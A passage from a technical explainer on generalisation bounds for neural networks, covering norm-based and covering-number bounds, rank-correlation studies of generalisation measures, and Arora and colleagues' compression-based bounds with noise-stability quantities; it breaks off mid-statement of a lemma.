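2. Choose τ = γ/(4BLP). Then no score moves by more than γ/4 and no margin by more than γ/2. Wherever f is wrong, g has a margin of at most γ/2, and wherever g has a margin of at most γ/2, f has one of at most γ. So we can apply the finite-class bound to g, and the only price is that we count the training errors of f at margin γ.
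3. Count how many networks g we need so that every f has one nearby. If layer i has W_i weights, its possible matrices form a ball of radius s_i in W_i dimensions. We place centres in this ball, no two closer than τs_i, until no more fit. Every matrix in the ball then has a centre within τs_i. Balls of half that radius around the centres do not overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius 3s_i/2, so comparing volumes shows that there are at most (3/τ)^(W_i) centres.
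4. Multiply over the layers. The total is (3/τ)^W = (12BLP/γ)^W networks, and its logarithm is

W · (ln P + ln(12BL/γ)).

The product of the norms is now inside a logarithm. With 19 layers of norm 2, ln P is 19 × ln 2, or about 13 nats per parameter. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) When B = γ, the other term adds 5.4 nats, so each weight needs 18.6 nats, or about 27 bits. With 20 million parameters and 50,000 examples, the finite-class bound gives a gap of at most about 61, close to the 67 from 32-bit storage. The caps have to be fixed before training, but one can list possible caps in advance and divide δ among them, which loosens the bound very little.

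If the spectral norms were 4 instead of 2, the counting bound would rise from 61 to about 80, while a norm-based bound would rise by a factor of 524,288.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also cover the class with finitely many networks, but they approximate the matrices using Maurey's sparsification lemma, which replaces a matrix with the average of k matrices that each have a single non-zero entry. The number of bits needed to specify one of these grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so the number of parameters almost disappears from the result. However, the error of the average shrinks only like 1/√k, so making the approximation P times more accurate takes P² times as many terms. With rounding, each extra bit per weight halves the error. An approximation 524,288 times more accurate therefore takes 19 more bits per weight with rounding, but 2.7 × 10¹¹ times as many terms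 with averaging.

The PAC-Bayes proof makes an equivalent choice. It uses the same tiny standard deviation σ for the noise and for the prior, the distribution fixed in advance, so a weight of ordinary size is very many standard deviations from the prior's centre. If the prior were as broad as the weights themselves, with standard deviation S, the KL divergence would be about ln(S/σ) per weight, and the bound would again amount to counting parameters.

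Averaging gives a smaller bound than counting parameters when the required accuracy is low. In the 19-layer example with 20 million parameters, if the last factor is at its minimum of 6,859, a rough calculation that ignores constants gives a break-even spectral norm of about 1.3 per layer. Above that, counting gives the smaller bound. Both bounds are vacuous at 50,000 examples.

### Long and Sedghi's bounds for convolutional networks

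Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, used the covering argument to get a bound that depends only mildly on depth. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so the proof needs to cover only the filter weights, and the bound does not depend on the number of pixels.

They assume that every layer starts with spectral norm 1, and they measure how far training moves it. Let β_i be the spectral norm of the change in layer i and β the sum over all layers. After training, layer i has norm at most 1 + β_i, and the product of these norms is at most (1 + β/L)^L, which is below e^β. This is the amplification P, and its logarithm is at most β. For β ≥ 5 the result is

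gap ≤ C₀ · √((W(β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where λ is the steepest slope of the loss, or 1/γ for a margin loss, and C₀ is a constant that they do not specify. They also prove a version for networks with almost no training error, which shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m.

They compare the bounds on a fully connected network with D units per layer. Each layer starts as the identity and ends as the identity plus a matrix with entries ±1/√D and spectral norm 1. The trained layers then have spectral norm 2, and β = L. With L = 19 and D = 1,024, this network has 19.9 million parameters. The table gives the main terms of their formulas for 50,000 examples, with λ and all unspecified constants set to 1.

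| Bound | Gap |
|---|---|
| √(W/m) | 20 |
| Long and Sedghi | 87 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir | 6 × 10²⁹ |

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir improved the Frobenius-norm bound in 2017 by replacing the factor c^L with L, but the bound still contains the product of the Frobenius norms, each of which is about 45 in this example. Long and Sedghi chose an example with large changes in every layer, which suits their bound. The ranking of the bounds could change for a network that stays very close to its starting point.

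Ledent, Lei and Kloft (2019) base an objection on that possibility in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*. They point out that Long and Sedghi's bound still scales with the number of parameters when the weights have hardly moved, while their own bound falls to a constant times √(1/m) or √(L/m). They are right about the formula above, but Long and Sedghi have a separate formula for β below 5, in which β multiplies √(W/m), so the parameter term vanishes as β goes to zero. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) has a result of the same form as the main formula, with the square root of the parameter count and the logarithm of the product of the layers' amplification factors.

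Long and Sedghi also trained a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of channels. The measured gap rose with the product of W and the distance from initialisation, as the bound would suggest. When they increased W alone, the gap stayed almost flat and the distance tended to fall. This fits their bound if the distance falls fast enough to offset the growth in W, but the bound has an unspecified constant, so it cannot be compared directly with the measured gap.

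### What happens when the network gets wider

Parameter counts explain generalisation poorly because the bound gets worse with every added unit, while real networks usually get better. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for a measure that matches this improvement. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 32,768 units on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. A hidden layer of 128 units was enough to fit the training data perfectly, but much wider networks did better on test images, even without regularisation.

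The weights of the hidden layer themselves grow with width, because there are more random starting weights. Their distance from the starting point shrinks. In a wide network each unit moves less and also has less influence on the output. The authors therefore decompose the network by units instead of by layers. For each unit they multiply the distance its incoming weights have moved by the length of its outgoing weight vector. With U for the hidden weights, U₀ for their starting values and V for the output weights, their bound has

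C ≈ (B²/γ²) · ‖V‖_F² · (‖U − U₀‖_F + ‖U₀‖)² + h,

up to logarithms and a factor for the number of classes.

Of the measures compared, only this one kept falling with width, up to networks with about 100 million parameters. The other norm-based measures fell at first, then rose strongly. In the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, the rise comes from ‖U − U₀‖₂,₁, which can exceed the Frobenius distance by a factor of √h when all h hidden units move by similar amounts. On CIFAR-10, the new measure also dropped below the VC bound for networks with more than 1,024 hidden units.

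All of these numbers are very large. At 1,024 units the network has about 3.2 million parameters, or 63 for each training image. If we take that count as a minimum for the VC measure, the guaranteed gap at the crossing point is about 8. For the widest network √(W/m) is about 45, while the new measure has fallen further below the VC bound. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues say the new measure is still much larger than the number of training examples. They recommend it for comparing networks of different sizes, where changing in the correct direction matters more than magnitude.

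### How well the measures rank trained networks

If norm-based measures are only good for comparing networks, one can test how well they do that. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran such a test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven training settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), with three values for each, and trained 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, so that all the networks fitted the data about equally well. Including repetitions and runs on SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

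For each measure, they computed a rank correlation with the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the networks in the same order as the gap, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the measure reverses the order. A measure can score well by accident, for instance by tracking only depth. They therefore also computed the correlation among networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings.

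| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| VC bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The parameter count and the VC bound increase with network size, but larger networks had smaller gaps. Both measures change only with depth and width, so their correlation with the gap is exactly zero for the other five settings. The spectral-norm bound, which resembles the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, does worse than either, because it is negatively correlated with the gap for all seven settings. With more dropout, for example, the gap usually shrinks but the norms grow.

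The path norm adds up a contribution from every route between an input and an output, based on the product of the weights along that route. Unlike a product of spectral norms, it does not assume that the worst directions of successive layers line up, and it ranks networks fairly well. A form of sharpness has the best result in the table. It depends on how much one can disturb the weights before the training error passes 10%.

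This result appears to contradict Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, who had found a close match between their measure and the gap. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, and the product of spectral norms followed the gap during training in both cases. Dividing the margins by their complexity measure also showed that handwritten digits are easier than CIFAR-10 and that random labels are harder than true ones. The norms can therefore separate true labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot do, but this is a much coarser test than ordering 2,187 networks that all learned the true labels.

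Even the better measures are unreliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures from the same study in 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting, a failure that an average correlation hides.

### Shallow networks in 2026

For networks with one hidden layer, norm-based bounds have since become much smaller than the parameter count. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path norm with the distance from initialisation. Their measure for a network with a single output is

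κ = Σ_j |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖,

where the sum runs over the hidden units, w_j is the incoming weight vector of unit j, w_j⁰ is its value before training, and v_j is its outgoing weight. A unit that moves far but hardly affects the output adds little, and so does an influential unit that stays where it started. The measure is never larger than the product of Frobenius norms, ‖U − U₀‖_F · ‖V‖_F, that Neyshabur, Li and colleagues had used. If only one of h units moves and all the outgoing weights are 1/√h, it is smaller by a factor of √h.

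Lei and Xie's bound on the gap has a term of order κB/√m and another for the hidden layer's output at its random starting weights. The width enters explicitly only through a logarithm. The usual proof pulls the length of a weight vector out of the ReLU, which works for the vector itself but not for its difference from its starting value. Lei and Xie instead sort the units into groups by how far their weights have moved, with each group covering distances up to twice those of the group before, and bound the complexity of each group separately. They also prove a lower bound that matches the complexity estimate up to a logarithmic factor.

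They tested the bound on two-class tasks, distinguishing the digit 1 from the digit 7 (13,007 training images) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The hidden layer had up to 262,144 units for the digits and 131,072 for CIFAR-10. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width, which none of the earlier bounds they compared it with did. The widest digit network has about 270 million parameters, which gives √(W/m) ≈ 144, so here the norm-based bound is more than 100 times smaller than the one from parameter counting.

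Lei and Xie call a bound non-vacuous if it is below 1, but to show that a classifier beats random guessing between two classes, the training loss plus the bound must be below 0.5. Their result also covers only networks with one hidden layer, where an error in the hidden weights passes through just one more matrix. It therefore does not address the product of norms that makes these bounds so large for a 19-layer network.

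## How compressing a trained network yields a bound

Norm-based bounds replace the parameter count, whereas Arora and colleagues kept it but applied it to a smaller network. Suppose a trained network f has far more parameters than training examples, and a much smaller network g gives nearly the same scores as f on the training images. Then g also makes few training errors, and since there are relatively few networks as small as g, its training error is close to its true error. The argument only requires that g exists, not that anyone uses it or can find it quickly, although Arora and colleagues give an explicit procedure in each of their examples.

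### The theorem

Let S be the training set, and let G be a class of small classifiers g_A, one for every setting A of their parameters. The network f is (γ,S)-compressible via G if some setting A satisfies

|f(x)[y] − g_A(x)[y]| ≤ γ

for every input x in S and every class y. The condition covers only the training inputs. Elsewhere the two networks may disagree completely.

A second version of the definition adds a helper string s, a list of numbers that one fixes, often at random, before seeing the training data. The small classifier may use s as well as A. For instance, if s contains the random weights from which training started, A only has to describe how training changed them, which takes fewer bits if they changed little.

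Theorem 2.1 of the paper concerns a class G in which A consists of q parameters with at most r possible values each. If f is (γ,S)-compressible via G, with or without a helper string, then with high probability over the m training examples there is a setting A with

L₀(g_A) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + O(√(q log r / m)).

The left side is the true error of the compressed network g, and L̂_γ(f) is the training margin loss of the original network f. The last term is the code-length bound from the first section, applied to g instead of f, because q log₂ r bits are enough to write down A.

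The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the helper string and list all the classifiers g_A. There are at most r^q of them, and the list does not depend on the data, so the argument for finite classes applies to it.
2. Choose ε = √(q ln r / m). By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the probability that any classifier on the list has a true error more than ε above its training error is then at most r^(−q). With only 100 parameters of two values each, that is already below 1 in 10³⁰.
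3. Compare the training errors of g with the margins of f. Take a training example on which the correct class leads by more than 2γ in f. Compression lowers the correct score by at most γ and raises any other score by at most γ, so the correct class still leads in g. Hence g errs only on training examples where the margin of f is at most 2γ.

Arora and colleagues write γ instead of 2γ in the last step. This is slightly too small if each score may move by γ, but halving that tolerance to γ/2 fixes the problem and changes only constants.

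The proof uses the margin only in the third step, to allow for the compression error. A larger γ allows a cruder and smaller g, but more training examples then count as errors. If the compression fails on a fraction ζ of the training examples, the bound grows by ζ.

In practice q depends on how well the trained network compresses, so it is unknown before training. One can handle this by preparing a list of classifiers for every q and giving the list for q a share δ/(q(q + 1)) of the failure probability, which barely loosens the bound. For q = 3,000 it adds about 16 to q ln r, which is about 16,600 if each parameter has 8 bits.

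*Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes that restates the theorem, mentions rounding every weight to 8 bits as the simplest way to shrink the class. For VGG-19 this lowers the bound from 67 to 33, provided that the rounded network still classifies the training images well. For a non-vacuous bound, g can take up at most about 117,000 bits, which is enough for only about 14,600 parameters of 8 bits, or one for every 1,400 in VGG-19. Rounding alone is therefore far from enough, and the number of parameters also has to fall.

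The chapter also mentions pruning, in which engineers delete most of a trained network's weights and retrain the rest. The pruned network's scores may no longer be close to the original's. But the first two steps of the proof apply to any classifier on the list, so one can skip the third step and use the pruned network's own training error.

### Why the helper string costs nothing

The string is fixed before the classifiers are listed, so it affects which classifiers are on the list but not how many there are. Only their number enters the union bound. The guarantee holds for each possible string, so it also holds for a random string of any length.

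The string must be independent of the training data. If it contained the training labels, a classifier with no parameters could look them up. With q = 0, the theorem would then give a true error of zero for a lookup table that has learned nothing.

### What the theorem covers

Arora and colleagues say in their first remark that the guarantee is for g, not f. It also holds for f if f and g are close on every possible input, not just the training inputs. They point out that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation, since those bounds cover only a randomised version of the network. They left the extension to f for future work.

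Their second remark contrasts the framework with uniform convergence, which requires fixing a class that contains f before the data arrive. "By contrast we have no hypothesis class," they write, only a single network with certain properties on a single training set. Strictly speaking, there is still a class, since the list of small classifiers must be fixed in advance. But the bound doesn't require counting the class that contains f, so it doesn't matter that the same architecture can memorise random labels.

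According to Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) in *Compression Implies Generalization*, the main advantage of the framework is that the compression may rely on anything one can measure on the training set, such as how much the ReLUs shrink the signal at each layer. With Rademacher complexity or a cover of the class, one can restrict the class, for instance to networks with small weight norms, but the restriction cannot depend on the training examples.

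"Compression" already had another meaning in learning theory. Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, proposed keeping a small subset of the training examples, from which a second procedure must recover a function that labels the whole training set correctly. For example, at most four positive points determine the smallest upright rectangle around all the positive points in a plane. Once we fix which four positions in the training set to keep, the other examples act as fresh test data, and a union bound over the roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁷ ways of choosing four positions out of 50,000 limits the gap to about 2 percentage points. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, describe a code for functions as the special case that keeps no examples. They also prove that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that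 keeps at most order d² log² d examples, whereas the previous bound was exponential in d. An AI system found the new proof autonomously. Snyder and Vishwanath (2018), in *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning*, apply sample compression to networks under an extra assumption about their margins. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) changes the training procedure so that a subset of the examples determines the network, and its bounds do not depend on the number of parameters. Princeton University's notes are therefore too strong in calling the technique "not applicable to deep learning". Below, compression always means a shorter description of the network.

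### A linear classifier with a wide margin

A linear classifier shows how a margin leads to a parameter count. Let c be a weight vector with h coordinates and length 1, and let every input x also have length 1. The classifier computes a single score, c·x, and answers with its sign. It has margin γ if the score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least γ on every training example. Compression then leaves the answers on the training examples unchanged if it changes each score by less than γ.

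To compress c, Arora and colleagues keep each coordinate i independently with probability p_i = 8c_i²/γ² and rescale it to c_i/p_i, which equals γ²/(8c_i). They set the other coordinates to zero. The squares of the coordinates sum to 1, so the expected number of non-zero entries is 8/γ². For γ = 0.1 that is 800, whether h is ten thousand or ten billion. If the formula gives a probability above 1, we leave the coordinate unchanged. At most 8/γ² coordinates can be that large.

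Suppose h is a million and every coordinate of c is 0.001. Then each coordinate survives with probability 0.0008, and the survivors grow to 1.25. The new vector looks nothing like c, yet it gives similar scores for most inputs:

- The average value of coordinate i is p_i · c_i/p_i = c_i, so on average the score is exactly c·x.
- The variance of coordinate i is at most c_i²/p_i = γ²/8. In the score it is multiplied by x_i², and the x_i² sum to 1, so the variance of the score is at most γ²/8 too.
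- Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation of γ or more by the variance divided by γ², which is 1/8. (Princeton University's notes use a looser variance and get 1/4.)

We also have to record which coordinates were kept. Each position among a million takes 20 bits, and 20 more are enough for its value, so the compressed classifier needs about 32,000 bits instead of the 32 million for the original weights. With 50,000 examples, the bound computed from this length is 0.47 instead of 15.

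But the coin tosses can change the answer on up to one training example in eight, on average, and the bound has to include this 0.125. Adding it to the 0.47 gives about 0.6, which is no better than guessing between two classes. More data shrinks the 0.47 but not the 0.125. The changed answers come from inputs that have much of their length in a single coordinate. If an input has 0.2 there and the coin keeps that coordinate, its contribution to the score jumps from 0.0002 to 0.25, enough to overturn a score of 0.1. If the training set has one such input for every coordinate, about 800 of them have this problem however the coins land.

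Keeping more entries makes failures rarer. The best compromise gives an error of order (1/(γ²m))^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas classical margin bounds for linear classifiers are of order √(1/(γ²m)).

To get the faster rate, Arora and colleagues apply a random linear transformation, which tends to spread a vector's length evenly over its coordinates. *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* (Blum, 2006) describes one version as a random rotation followed by keeping only the first few coordinates. Any particular rotation concentrates some inputs on one coordinate, so the transformation must be chosen at random and fixed before training. It is then very unlikely to be a bad one for the training set, and it goes into the helper string.

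In their detailed version, the helper string holds k random vectors v₁, …, v_k with Gaussian entries. The only parameters are the k numbers z_i = v_i·c, and the compressed classifier is

ĉ = (z₁v₁ + … + z_kv_k)/k.

The compressed classifier's score on x is the average of the k products (v_i·c)(v_i·x), each of which has mean c·x. Because the terms are independent, large deviations of the average are much rarer than Chebyshev's inequality guarantees, and k = 16 ln(1/η)/γ² terms reduce the failure probability for a given input to η. With γ = 0.1 and η = 1/50,000, k is about 17,300. If h is a million, the helper string contains about 17 billion random numbers, which don't count as parameters in the bound.

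The table compares the two methods for γ = 0.1 and a million coordinates, with 8 bits for each z_i and η = 1/m.

| Training examples | Coin tosses | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 10 million | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The constant 16 makes the projection's bound worse when there are few data, but the bound keeps falling as the data grow. Blum had already concluded that a problem with margin γ is an "O(1/γ²)-dimensional problem", however many coordinates the inputs have. Grønlund and colleagues use a similar projection and a random rounding step to recover the strongest known bounds for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained for a wide margin.

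In the same example, adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of c changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. A classifier whose margin is much larger than σ therefore gives the same answers with or without the noise. Compression also changes c in a noise-like way, so a large margin makes the classifier compressible too.

### The older norm-based bound as a compression

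The same theorem gives a short proof of the bound that Neyshabur and colleagues derived in 2017 with PAC-Bayes and spectral norms. The proof compresses the network by simplifying each weight matrix. A matrix A stretches space by different factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm ‖A‖, and the squares of all the singular values sum to ‖A‖_F². The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. One can write an h × h matrix of rank k as the product of an h × k and a k × h matrix, which takes fewer numbers (2hk instead of h²) if k is below h/2.

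Suppose we delete every singular value smaller than τ‖A‖. The matrix changes by at most τ‖A‖ in spectral norm. Each remaining singular value is at least τ‖A‖, so if k of them remain, then kτ²‖A‖² ≤ ‖A‖_F². The rank is therefore at most

‖A‖_F² / (τ²‖A‖²).

A larger τ deletes more, but the error has to stay within the margin after passing through the rest of the network. Let P again be the product of the spectral norms and B the length of the longest input. In the worst case, truncating one layer moves the scores by at most τBP. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that changing all L layers together moves them by at most e·τLBP, where e ≈ 2.72 allows for errors in one layer that pass through other layers that have also changed. The scores therefore move by at most γ if

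τ = γ/(eLBP).

Inserting this τ into the estimate of the rank, multiplying by 2h and adding up the layers gives a total of

q = 2e² · (B²P²/γ²) · L²h · Σ ‖A_i‖_F²/‖A_i‖²

parameters. Apart from the constant, this is the capacity term C in the PAC-Bayes bound. Rounding the remaining numbers to a finite set of values adds only logarithmic factors. Arora and colleagues read the sum of ratios as a natural measure of the true parameter count of the layers, since each ratio is at most the rank.

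The rest of the formula comes from the tiny threshold τ. With 19 layers of spectral norm 2 and a margin as large as B, τ is 1 in 27 million. That is smaller than the relative rounding error of a 32-bit number, so truncation would remove almost nothing from a real weight matrix. Yet for a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, where ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖² is about 250, the formula estimates the rank at 2 × 10¹⁷, although the rank cannot exceed 1,000. Storing each matrix in full whenever the estimate exceeds h/2 would bring the count back to the ordinary number of parameters.

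Even in the most favourable case, with P = 1 and B = γ, the threshold is only 1/52 of the largest singular value. The rank estimate for 19 layers is then below h/2 only if the layers have more than about 5,300 units, even when the ratio has its smallest possible value, 1.

The older bound is therefore a compression bound whose compression method allows for the worst case in every layer. As a benefit, the limit on the error holds for every input of length at most B, inside or outside the training set, so f and g stay close on all such inputs and the guarantee carries over to the original network. But if errors in a trained network shrink on their way to the output, one can compress each layer much further. Arora and colleagues went on to measure whether the errors shrink.

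## How noise stability lets a network be compressed further

Arora and colleagues found that errors shrink on their way to the output of a trained VGG-19. They added Gaussian noise to one layer's input vector, scaled to 10% of that vector's length. At every layer above, they measured how far the noise moved that layer's vector, as a fraction of the vector's length. This relative error fell rapidly for every starting layer they tried, whereas a worst-case analysis has to let it grow by a factor of the spectral norm at every layer.

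Arora (2021), in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, describes the experiment with much stronger noise, with the same norm as the signal, and mentions similar results for other architectures. Arora compares trained networks to John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which relies on redundancy. If a network contains that much redundancy, a good compression method should remove some of it.

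### Noise sensitivity

The relative error falls when a layer stretches the signal more than it stretches the noise. To measure this, let M be any function from vectors to vectors, x an input, and ξ a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise sensitivity of M at x is

ψ(M, x) = average over ξ of ‖M(x + ‖x‖ξ) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖².

For a matrix, the difference in the numerator is ‖x‖ · Mξ, and the average of ‖Mξ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. So the noise sensitivity of a matrix is

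‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖².

The 100 × 100 identity matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of 100 and leaves the length of x unchanged, so its noise sensitivity is 100 at every input. The noise has 100 coordinates, so its squared length is on average 100 times that of the signal, and the identity matrix leaves both unchanged.

A rank-one matrix that keeps only the part of its input along one direction v has a squared Frobenius norm of 1. If the input x points along v, the matrix keeps the whole signal and removes 99% of the noise's squared length, so the noise sensitivity is 1. At an input 60 degrees away from v the sensitivity is 4, and at a random input it is typically 100 or more. A layer therefore damps noise only if it has a few strong directions and the signal lies along them.

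Since ‖Mx‖ is at most ‖M‖ · ‖x‖, the sensitivity is at least ‖M‖_F²/‖M‖². This ratio is the stable rank, which the norm-based bounds used to count a matrix's directions.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) use the term "noise stability" differently in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. They add correlated noise to all inputs of a Transformer at once and use the similarity of the two outputs to measure how simple the learned function is.

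### Four quantities to measure on the training set

Arora and colleagues describe a deep network's noise stability with four quantities, which they measure on the training set S. Let x_i be the vector that enters the ReLUs of layer i, and let φ apply the ReLU to each coordinate. Then x_i = A_i φ(x_(i−1)), and x_L is the vector of scores f(x).

**Layer cushion.** The layer cushion μ_i is the largest number for which every x in S satisfies

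μ_i · ‖A_i‖_F · ‖φ(x_(i−1))‖ ≤ ‖A_i φ(x_(i−1))‖.

The layer cushion μ_i is the ratio of the length of a layer's output to the greatest length that a matrix with the same Frobenius norm could produce from the same input, taken at the training example where this ratio is smallest. It lies between 0 and 1, and 1/μ_i² is the layer's noise sensitivity at that example. A 100 × 100 identity matrix has a cushion of 0.1, and a rank-one matrix aligned with its input has a cushion of 1. A larger cushion gives a smaller generalisation bound.

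**Interlayer cushion.** Noise from layer i also passes through later layers. The Jacobian J_(i,j) is the matrix of slopes that describes how x_j responds to tiny changes in x_i. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the layers in between act on x_i exactly like this matrix. The interlayer cushion μ_(i,j) is the largest number for which every x in S satisfies

μ_(i,j) · ‖J_(i,j)‖_F · ‖x_i‖ ≤ ‖J_(i,j) x_i‖.

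This is the layer cushion for a stack of layers, and larger is again better. The bound uses μ_(i→), the smallest value over all layers j ≥ i. When j = i, the Jacobian is the identity, so μ_(i→) can't exceed 1/√h_i for a layer with h_i units, which is about 0.032 for 1,000 units.

In VGG-19 this ceiling sets the value for every layer except the first, so the later layers damp noise more than the bound can take into account. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) removes the ceiling by replacing the Jacobian's Frobenius norm with its spectral norm, but uses the quantity for a different purpose.

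**Activation contraction.** ReLUs set negative numbers to zero and so shorten the signal. The activation contraction c is the smallest number for which every layer and every x in S satisfy

‖φ(x_i)‖ ≥ ‖x_i‖ / c.

If half of the units are active and their sizes are typical, the squared length halves, so c is about 1.4. A smaller c is better, and the minimum is 1.

**Interlayer smoothness.** The Jacobian describes only tiny disturbances, and larger ones switch some ReLUs. Let e be the error that compression creates at layer i, and let M_(i,j) be the true function from layer i to layer j. The interlayer smoothness ρ is the largest number such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the randomness of the compression, all layers i < j and all x in S satisfy

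‖M_(i,j)(x_i + e) − J_(i,j)(x_i + e)‖ ≤ (‖e‖ / ‖x_i‖) · ‖x_j‖ / ρ.

The left side is the part of the disturbance at layer j that comes from switching units. With ρ = 10, an error of 5% at layer i may cause a deviation of at most 0.5% from the Jacobian's prediction. Larger is better. (The original definition has "smallest" where it needs "largest", which is how Kuditipudi and colleagues state it.)

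### What the measurements show

Arora and colleagues plotted the four quantities for each layer of VGG-19 over the training images, before and after training. Training greatly increased the layer cushion, especially from the eighth layer upwards, where most of the parameters are. The other three stayed favourable. They conclude that the layer cushion drives generalisation, while the other quantities keep the network away from the worst case.

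They also trained two copies of AlexNet to 100% training accuracy, one on the true CIFAR-10 labels and one on shuffled labels. The first reached 77.22% validation accuracy and the second 9.86%. The first also had larger layer cushions and smaller activation contraction, so these quantities differed between the network that learned and the one that memorised. They cite an experiment by Ari Morcos and others on a related property, stability to noise at individual units. This stability improved during training together with generalisation, and networks trained on random data lacked it.

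Kuditipudi and colleagues found similar values in VGG-11 trained with a form of dropout that switches off whole channels. Without this dropout, the first few layers were less stable but the rest were much the same, so noise stability does not depend on adding noise during training. They also prove that a path of ten straight segments in weight space connects any two sufficiently noise-stable networks, and the loss barely rises along it. On a straight line between two trained VGG-11 networks, by contrast, accuracy fell as low as 10%.

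Architecture also affects noise stability. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares plain networks with residual ones, in which each block adds its input to its output. With both 20 and 32 layers, the residual networks had larger layer cushions at all but two layers.

### Compressing one matrix

To benefit from this damping, compression has to make errors that look like random noise to the rest of the network. Cutting off small singular values doesn't guarantee this, because the error then has fixed directions that the next layer might amplify. Arora and colleagues use a random projection instead, the matrix version of the one for linear classifiers. Their Algorithm 1 takes a weight matrix A, an accuracy ε and a failure probability η:

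1. Draw k = log(1/η)/ε² random matrices M₁, …, M_k of the same shape as A. Every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. These matrices form the helper string.
2. For each M_t, multiply it with A entry by entry and add up the products. The result is a single number, the inner product ⟨A, M_t⟩.
3. Multiply M_t by this number to get Z_t = ⟨A, M_t⟩ M_t.
4. Output the average Â = (Z₁ + … + Z_k)/k.

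As with linear classifiers, only the k inner products count as parameters.

For example, let A have rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). If M₁ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), its inner product with A is 3 + 4 = 7, so Z₁ has rows (7, −7) and (7, 7). If M₂ has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), its inner product with A is 3 − 4 = −1, so Z₂ has rows (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The average of Z₁ and Z₂ has rows (3, −4) and (4, 4). The average of Z over all 16 possible sign matrices is exactly A, because each entry of A is multiplied by the square of its own sign, which is always 1, while the products of different signs average to zero.

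For any two vectors u and v chosen without looking at the sign matrices, the algorithm guarantees

|uᵀÂv − uᵀAv| ≤ ε · ‖A‖_F · ‖u‖ · ‖v‖

except with probability η. The formula for k is slightly optimistic. Grønlund and colleagues, who proved the result again with explicit constants, need a factor of 32 in front of the logarithm.

Suppose A is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, ε is 0.1 and η is one in ten billion. Ignoring the constant, k is about 2,300, so 2,300 numbers replace a million. The compressed matrix Â is far from A, since the error Â − A has a Frobenius norm about 21 times that of A. But the error is spread evenly over a million entries with random signs, so almost all of it cancels for any given input and output direction.

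The error cancels less in the length of the whole output. The output has 1,000 coordinates, each with a small error, and the combined error has length about 0.66 · ‖A‖_F · ‖v‖. The true output has length μ · ‖A‖_F · ‖v‖, where μ is the cushion at this input, so with μ = 0.2 the error is more than three times as long as the true output. Keeping the layer's own output accurate therefore requires making ε smaller by a factor of about √h, which is why μ_(i→) is at most 1/√h_i.

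Lemma 2 of the paper turns the guarantee for two vectors into one for a whole list of pairs (U, x), where U is a matrix and x a vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair on the list satisfies

‖U(Â − A)x‖ ≤ ε · ‖A‖_F · ‖U‖_F · ‖x‖.

The proof applies the guarantee to each row of U, then adds up the failure probabilities and the squared errors. In a network, x is the input to the layer and U is the Jacobian from this layer to a later one. The left side is the error that compressing A causes at the later layer, provided no unit switches on or off. This proof uses the Jacobian of the real network on a real input where the norm-based proof used a product of spectral norms. The interlayer cushion limits the Jacobian's size.

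### Compressing all the layers

Lemma 3 applies Algorithm 1 to every layer with fresh sign matrices. It says that if ρ ≥ 3L, then for any ε up to 1 the compressed network f̃ satisfies

‖f(x) − f̃(x)‖ ≤ ε · ‖f(x)‖ for every x in S

with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and that f̃ has

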